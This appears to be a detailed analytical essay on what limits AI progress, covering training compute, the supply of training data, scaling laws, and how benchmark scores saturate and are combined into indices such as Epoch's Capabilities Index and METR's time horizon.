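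Strong revenue makes a sudden drop in investment less likely in the next year or two, but it doesn't remove the longer-term limit. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, for example by automating a large share of work. In that case, the returns could pay for investments that now look impossible, and robots or better project planning might shorten construction times. Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth could continue past the late 2020s only under such conditions. AI revenue is still about 0.3% of world output, too little to show whether those conditions will arise.

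### Slower growth would not mean a halt

A slowdown would still leave companies with more compute every year. Suppose spending on AI chips had stayed at its 2025 level, when manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents, and performance per dollar had kept improving 1.49x a year. The cumulative total sold would have risen from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 39 million a year later and 68 million the year after that. Its growth would have started at almost 2x a year and fallen toward 1.49x. Companies would also keep finding better ways to train models on the chips they already had.

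At 5x a year, training compute grows tenfold in 17 months. If a developer could not increase its spending or lengthen its training runs, and relied only on cheaper computing, the same increase would take almost six years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. They used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, which imply that the company's compute growth will slow from about 2028. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research and training compute. If compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude per year, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 months.

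On this model, AI systems would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. An 80% success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the search for better methods is limited by compute for experiments, not by researchers' labor. If AI systems take over much of that labor and can make progress with fewer experiments, the delays would be shorter.

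## The supply of training data

A developer that has secured chips, power and money still needs something to train its model on. Extra compute can go into a larger model, more text or both. The formula behind the Chinchilla rule, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, shows why developers want both:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting new text. E is the part that no model can remove, because the words so far never fully determine the next one. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters (N) grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens (D) grows. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Enlarging only the model can shrink the second term nearly to zero, but it leaves the third unchanged.

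The two exponents are similar, so the best use of compute is to increase N and D about equally, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

Data needs grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows 5x a year, the data needed grows about 2.2x a year. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, needs about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a run of 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP, which is 9 to 30 times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

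The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on more text than the rule recommends, which is known as overtraining. Overtraining by a factor of five, to 100 tokens per parameter, multiplies the data needed for the same training compute by √5, or about 2.2.

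### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of text in five ways. An estimate based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, came to 96 trillion words. One based on posts on popular platforms came to 440 trillion, and one based on the number of internet users came to 2 quadrillion. Combining all five methods produced a range from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion. The paper suggested that a company such as Google could probably obtain 100 trillion words, and that reaching 10 quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record messages, phone calls and meetings.

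They expected high-quality text to run out much sooner, before 2026 and most likely in 2024. Existing training sets were about half web text, with books, scientific papers, code and news making up most of the rest. From the available books, papers and code, they estimated that a high-quality dataset could reach 9 trillion words. The largest dataset in use had 2 trillion, and datasets were growing more than 50% a year.

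Their 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, attributes the change to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little degradation, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. This figure is already adjusted for quality and repetition, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count repetition twice.

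The revision projects that the largest training run will use 5×10²⁸ FLOP when the stock of data runs out. This is higher than the 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP calculated above because the revision projects that datasets will reach the size of the available stock at about 400 trillion tokens. The stock would run out sooner with overtraining, in 2027 if developers overtrain fivefold and in 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold.

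The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand for training data but underestimated the supply. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the 9 trillion the forecast had estimated were available. Training sets could keep growing because much more of the web turned out to be usable than expected.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, and developers rarely disclose the size of their datasets. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-6 Astra would have needed 55 to 100 trillion tokens, at most a third of the estimated stock. If the largest runs keep growing as they did from GPT-4 to Astra, they will reach 5×10²⁸ FLOP between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecast's median of 2028 looks slightly early for models that follow the Chinchilla rule, but it could be too late for overtrained models.

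New human text adds little to the stock. Web text grows about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), and models now write some of it. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The supply of text also varies by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

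Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of training data by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write new text would be slow. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

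### Training on the same text again

The easiest way to get more training out of a dataset is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each repeat helps a little less than the one before, so that extra passes eventually add nothing. Their formula does not allow for repetition making a model worse.

Later experiments found that it does. When a model sees the same text too often, it starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, making up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their law, they add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

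penalty = P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a fitted constant. Larger models overfit faster, and more unique text reduces overfitting. In the most detailed version, each extra pass does more harm than the last.

The new law gives larger models and fewer passes over the data than the older formulas do. In one test, researchers used each formula to set the model size and number of passes for training with 2×10¹⁹ FLOP on 500 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, gave a 700-million-parameter model and 10 passes. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The model based on the new law had the lowest perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 17.7, compared with 19.3 for Muennighoff's and 20.4 for Chinchilla's.

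That advice assumes a fixed dataset. When a developer can buy more text, the best plan depends on the text's price. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) finds that higher data prices favor smaller datasets and more passes over them.

### Plentiful compute and scarce data

Several recent experiments test how far compute can replace text. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers improved results by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorizing. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling) also helped.

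An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that this factor would rise to 5.17 with unlimited compute, and they found similar data savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Running an ensemble takes more compute than running one of its models, but a single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of an ensemble's improvement when they trained it on the original data mixed with text from that ensemble, which was eight times its size.

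But replacing data with compute takes a great deal of compute. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. When they reproduced Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the predicted loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose as compute increased. With hyperparameters tuned for each model size, plus ensembling, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The Chinchilla rule would use only 3×10¹⁵ FLOP for 100 million tokens, so 10²⁰ FLOP is more than 30,000 times the usual amount. No developer could afford to exceed the rule by that much in a frontier run.

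Large savings in data can also correspond to small gains in performance. In the Slowrun challenge, which asks researchers to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, the baseline in *q0* (2026) already matches a reference model trained on a billion, a tenfold saving. Loss on the reference curve falls from 4.73 at 100 million tokens to 3.05 at a billion, but only to 2.97 at 1.4 billion, so beyond a billion tokens a slight drop in loss counts as a large saving in data.

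An approach that takes less compute is to use the same layers more than once for each token. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary 700-million-parameter model with one of similar size that sends each token through its layers twice. The looped model matched the ordinary one's 400-billion-token result after training on 233 billion tokens, 42% fewer. Each token took about twice as much compute, so the looped model used about 16% more compute in total. This test used far more text than the others, but still hundreds of times less than a frontier run.

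### Images, video and text written by models

Epoch AI estimated in its 2024 scaling report that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, this material would add about 400 trillion tokens to roughly 500 trillion tokens of web text. Under the square-root rule, that would allow a training run about 3.5 times larger. Epoch AI instead estimated a tenfold increase, which would require images and video each to add as many tokens as text. If training compute grows 4x a year, a tenfold gain would last between one and two years.

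The estimate assumes that images are encoded compactly, though some models use 1,024 tokens per image. It also assumes that pictures can teach a model much of what it would otherwise learn from text. Some experiments have found that training on several kinds of data together helps, but there is too little research to say how much. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the stock of images and video was too small to prevent a shortage.

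Models can also generate training data. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. Models trained repeatedly on such text can lose the variety of human writing, but mixing in human text reduces this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on an earlier model's training data plus text the earlier model had generated, and the new model performed better at the same size.

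Good synthetic text takes compute to produce. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses its current model to write the training text for a new model, which will be trained with ten times as much compute. The current model works step by step, so it generates ten times as many tokens as it keeps. It has about a third as many parameters as the new model, and generating a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Generating the text therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. Epoch AI called this approach speculative because no one had shown it working in the pretraining of a frontier model.

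Checking answers is often easier than producing them, so synthetic data works best where a program can test the result, as in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning relies on the same advantage, because the developer needs tasks that a program can grade, rather than finished text.

Reinforcement learning lets total training compute grow faster than the text supply. If half of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, the run needs 29% less pretraining text than if all of it went to pretraining. But many kinds of writing have no answer that a program can check.

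### Whether data will run short before 2030

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI expected power and chips to limit training before data did. Its estimate for data, which counts images, video and repeated passes over the same material, was the most uncertain of the four limits it examined. But Lovelace and colleagues think data is already the bottleneck, partly because developers now filter text heavily and repeat the best of it.

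Forum estimates from 2026 suggest that the largest models of 2028 will need several times more training data than is available. The main reason is sparsity, which means using only some of a model's parameters for each token. Sparsity makes better use of compute but raises the optimal number of training tokens per active parameter. The estimates start from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found for large Llama 3 models. They raise it to 120 for models with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and to 240 for models with thirty times as many.

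The table applies the square-root rule to each ratio.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Data for 2×10²⁸ FLOP | Data for 2×10²⁹ FLOP | Run that uses 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 260 trillion | 820 trillion | 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Overtrained fivefold | 100 | 580 trillion | 1.8 quadrillion | 5.4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| Sparse, 8 times as many total parameters | 120 | 630 trillion | 2.0 quadrillion | 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP |
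| Sparse, 30 times as many total parameters | 240 | 890 trillion | 2.8 quadrillion | 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP |

The forum calculation assumes that a 2028 model will use 2×10²⁸ FLOP and the sparsest design, and that developers have 200 trillion unique tokens of text and other data. The model would then need about 4.5 times that much data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same run would need no more data than Epoch AI estimates is available, so the disagreement is mostly about how many tokens each parameter needs. Higher ratios of tokens to parameters are closer to current practice, because many leading models are sparse and developers often overtrain. At those ratios, a run slightly larger than the highest estimate for Astra could already use 300 trillion tokens.

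Even a 4.5-fold shortfall would not stop such a run. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining (2026)* treats repeated text as equivalent to a smaller amount of new text. In the forum calculation, the model is about twice as large as it would otherwise be and trains on the data about twice. The shortage reduces the expected gain in effective pretraining compute between 2026 and 2028 from about 30-fold to 20-fold, though that reduction is a guess. Developers may also have more data than outsiders assume, including code collected from their users, or they could choose less sparse models.

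Shortages are therefore likely to make pretraining more expensive before 2030, especially for sparse models, but not to limit its size. Two or three passes over the data are within the range that worked in Lovelace and colleagues' small-scale tests. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be harder to supply. With the sparsest design, it would need 14 times the forum's 200 trillion unique tokens, and repeating data would probably not be enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI calculates that enlarging a model while keeping its data at 300 trillion tokens can help at most as much as using about 100 times more compute, after which progress levels off.

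## How scores on a single benchmark rise and level off

A benchmark's limits, unlike those on training compute, are part of the test itself: the difficulty of its tasks, the score a model can get by guessing, and the mistakes in its answer key. Together they give most score histories an S shape, so a forecaster who extends a straight line from past scores can be wrong by tens of percentage points within a year.

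### Why the curve is S-shaped

Benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones. A standard model of testing gives every task a difficulty b and every AI model an ability a, and puts the chance of a correct answer at

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

A model's score hardly moves while almost all the tasks are too hard for it. The score climbs fastest as the model's ability passes through the range of difficulty where most tasks lie, and slows once only the hardest tasks are left. If ability rises at a steady pace, the score follows an S-shaped curve over time. The more similar the tasks are in difficulty, the steeper the curve.

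Guessing and faulty tasks squeeze the S from both ends. MMLU, published in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, and random guessing earns 25%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, as Lee notes. A simple adjustment shows how far a model has come between these two limits:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

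| Model | MMLU score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 11% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 28% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 96% |

The raw score rose 42.5 points in the under three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only 3.8 points in the next two years. A straight line through the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores would have passed 100% in early 2024. We can infer little about the models from the slowdown, because GPT-4 had already covered nine-tenths of the distance from the score for guessing to the ceiling.

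### Extrapolating on the logit scale

A transformation called the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, straightens the S:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 2% has −3.9 and 98% has +3.9. If the logit rises by k a year, the score p rises at a rate of k × p × (1 − p). With k = 3.5, that is about 7 percentage points a year when the score is 2%, 88 points at 50% and 17 at 95%. A straight-line forecast made from the bottom of the curve will therefore be far too low, and one made from the middle will soon be too high.

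FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, is a good test case because its scores covered almost the whole range in two years. Models submit each answer as a short program and get no partial credit, so guessing earns close to nothing. At the end of 2024 the best score was 2.0%, or 24% after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and at the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Starting from 2%, the logit forecast for the end of 2026 goes as follows:

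end of 2024: ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89

end of 2025: ln(0.407 / 0.593) = −0.38, a gain of 3.52

end of 2026: −0.38 + 3.52 = 3.14, which converts back to 96%

The table repeats the calculation with other baselines. The 10% is a hypothetical value between the two real ones.

| Best score at end of 2024 | Straight line, end of 2026 | Logit line, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% | 81% |
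| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score reached 94% by September 2026. The logit line from 2% gives 89% for the middle of that month, which is slightly too low. The baseline matters at least as much as the formula, since the same formula with the 24% baseline was off by more than 30 points, worse than a straight line from 2%.

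Either 2% or 24% is a defensible baseline. No model had scored above 2% before o3 scored 24%, and OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. Counting o3 puts a large jump just before the starting date, so the growth rate reflects only the slower months that followed, whereas excluding it treats the jump as part of a normal year. Two points aren't enough to tell which year is normal, and a line fitted to several years of records would depend less on one announcement. Ordinary measurement error matters less than whether o3 is counted, since a baseline of 1% would give 98% and one of 4% would give 92%.

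### Which problems the scores refer to

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them as examples and normally reports scores on the rest.

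The scores in the forecast come from different versions of the test. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses a private problem set dated February 2025, which is later than the 2% and 24% results. The 40.7% almost certainly refers to Tiers 1 to 3 of that set, since OpenAI reported 40.3% on those tiers for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, a difference of about one problem. The 94% came after a major correction to the test and probably refers to the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. It can't be the Tier 4 record, because GPT-6 Astra scored higher on that tier in the same month.

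When Epoch AI built FrontierMath, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, this version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version |
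|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40% | | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% | corrected |

The scores for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, those for Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and those for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

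Much of the rise between March and June may come from the repairs. If a third of the original problems had answers that no correct solution could match, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would amount to 75% of the sound problems, and the repairs would account for two-thirds of the 37-point gap to Fable 5. If every error Epoch AI found had made its problem unsolvable, the repairs would account for the whole gap. Some errors were probably less serious, and the repaired problems may be harder or easier than the others.

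The same assumption changes the forecasts. When scores are measured as a share of sound problems, with a ceiling of 67%, the logit lines reach 99% from the 2% baseline and 81% from the 24% baseline. Faulty problems could explain about 20 points of the shortfall in the forecast from the 24% baseline, if the late-2024 set had a similar share of them. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could not have made this adjustment, because the only published error rate was 1 in 20.

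### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Logit extrapolation assumes that ability grows smoothly, which some researchers have disputed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that only larger models have and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. On a typical graph, accuracy stays at the level of random guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it past a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as one example of such an ability.

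Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Arithmetic shows how. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p²⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
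|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a benchmark is scored without partial credit, a model's score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even though the model is improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results using measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They acknowledged that some real discontinuities might exist.

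Their argument explains many of the graphs but doesn't make the scores much easier to forecast. A program that is 95% correct may still not run, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Smooth measures also help only people with access to them. A developer can track the probability its models give to the right answer, but outsiders usually see only published accuracy. If that accuracy is zero, its logit is minus infinity, so outsiders have nothing to extrapolate.

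Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by pretraining loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if it appears only in models whose loss is low enough. Since loss follows scaling laws, this could make it possible to predict when an ability will appear. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after the data they were given changed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and, after post-training, at following instructions. A jump on a particular task may then reflect a general skill that had already been improving.

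There is also some evidence of jumps that scoring can't explain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. The models were small, so the result shows that such changes can happen but is little evidence of how common they are in frontier models.

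Scores can still jump sharply between one release and the next. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar environments, OpenAI lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, the next-best model in its comparison. The gap is 7.7 on the logit scale, more than twice the gain in FrontierMath scores during 2025. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may explain part of the gap. Fitting a line to the earlier scores would not have predicted this result.

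### What ends a benchmark's usefulness

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made a systematic study of saturation across 60 text benchmarks, most of them widely used by developers. They ask whether a test can still tell the best models apart, and measure this with an index between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. The smaller R is, the closer the saturation index is to 1. The index was 0.7 or above for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

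The index can differ from the ordinary use of "saturated." OpenAI calls FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated because Astra solved all but one of its 41 private problems. But the fifth-best model in OpenAI's table scored 73%, so the index is only about 0.18. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has an index of 0.93 on scores from the same table, where first and fifth place are 2.3 points apart. Both benchmarks have almost no room left for a new record, and only Tier 4 could still rank the models behind Astra.

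Benchmarks often saturate early. In the study, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is small and not statistically significant. The study compares benchmarks of different ages at one moment instead of following each over time, so it can't be used to estimate how long a typical benchmark takes to saturate. Its results are consistent with the RAND review's finding that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

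The count of 29 also depends on a technical choice. To keep a few huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the scores look much noisier. On a 500-question test with scores near 80%, the top five scores count as highly saturated when they are within about 7 points of each other, whereas using all 500 questions would lower that threshold to 1.5 points. Switching to the full number left only 18% of benchmarks in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed. Because more questions mean less noise, the formula also partly builds in one of the main findings, that larger tests saturate less.

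Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to how durable a benchmark was, but only four of the benchmarks had private test sets, too few to show whether secrecy helps. Multilingual tests looked more durable mainly because they were newer. Expert-written tests were more durable than others of similar age.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, including leaked questions as well as wrong answers. Errors can keep scores below 100% long after models have mastered the material, and they make it hard to determine the highest achievable score. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, separate analyses put the error rate between 5 and 10%. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, yet the best single score at the end of 2025 was 81%. The best score a year earlier was 72%, which some forecasters placed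 on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found the slow finish puzzling because neither the known errors nor the problems no model had solved fully explained it.

When benchmark questions or solutions leak into the training data, a model can remember answers it should have to work out, which raises its score. This was a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. On those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign that access helped.

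A model with a top score on a benchmark can do much worse on new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Older vulnerabilities may appear in training data, so OpenAI built a second version using only vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the new tasks are harder, but a forecaster who relied on the original would have thought Astra had mastered the skill.

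Developers can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the test, even if no test questions have leaked. Anthropic has often put SWE-bench Verified first in its model announcements, which gives its engineers a reason to improve that score. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings that SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the software projects the benchmark draws on, and that some of its automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

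Once a benchmark is saturated, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start low again. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Its lead author helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. For mathematics, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026, so no answer could have leaked to a model trained before then. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. In separate attempts outside the benchmark's rules, with larger budgets and repeated tries, Astra solved five of the problems at least once.

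A score as low as two successes in 68 attempts is a poor starting point for a forecast, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. That interval spans 3.4 on the logit scale, nearly as much as FrontierMath scores rose in all of 2025.

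## Scales that join many benchmarks

To follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate, researchers put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI links them statistically in its Capabilities Index (ECI), using models scored on more than one of them. METR's time horizon instead orders tasks by how long they take people.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assign each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

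score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-curve for a single task, applied to a whole benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the curve is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty. Epoch AI compares the scale to chess ratings, which can rate puzzles as well as players.

On the logit scale, the formula becomes a straight line:

logit(score) = α(C − D)

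Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 4 |

X's 50% on the easy test has a logit of 0, so its capability is 0. Y's 88% on the same test has a logit of 2, so its capability is 2. Y's 27% on the hard test has a logit of −1, so that test is one unit above Y, at 3. Z's 73% on the hard test has a logit of 1, so its capability is 4. X and Z have no test in common, but the calculation places them four units apart. It also predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy test and X would score 5% on the hard one.

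The comparison depends on Y. If someone reran Y with better settings and it scored 38% on the hard test, that test's difficulty would fall to 2.5 and Z's capability to 3.5, although nobody had retested Z. The comparison also depends on the slope. With the original scores and a slope of 2 for the hard test, Z's capability would be 3. The four scores in the table aren't enough to determine the slope, but a fifth could be. If X scored 5% on the hard test, the slope would have to be about 1.

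Ho and colleagues had far more overlap, with 1,324 scores covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have done little to link the benchmarks to one another. They used neither release dates nor training compute in the calculation, so they didn't assume that models improve over time. The best models nevertheless improved fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

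### What a point on the index means

The scores determine only the product α(C − D). Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If that version is the anchor,

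index = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

Growth of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 points a year. A 20-point difference means only that two models are as far apart as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

Points from different versions of the index may not be the same size. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The periods differ, and the benchmarks may too, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models are improving faster.

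Old scores can also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new results, except those of the two anchor models, which stay fixed. Very hard new benchmarks are a likely cause. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so their scores provide little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Later models that score higher would correct the estimate and could change the ratings of earlier models. Checking an old forecast therefore requires taking all the scores from the same version of the index.

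In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a Bayesian version. The original method finds one best value for each model, and Ho and colleagues calculated error bars separately by checking how far each value could move before the fit became 5% worse. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the scores to narrow it. The result includes these narrowed ranges, which are wider for models with few scores. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary.

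The index also uses one number to describe a model's abilities, which works fairly well on average. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explains 81% of the variation between models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A company that concentrates on programming can therefore be further ahead at programming than its models' index scores suggest.

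### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take human professionals, a unit that has meaning outside the data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete its tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If METR has no reliable timing, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

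Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β is the slope, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. For any other success rate p,

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

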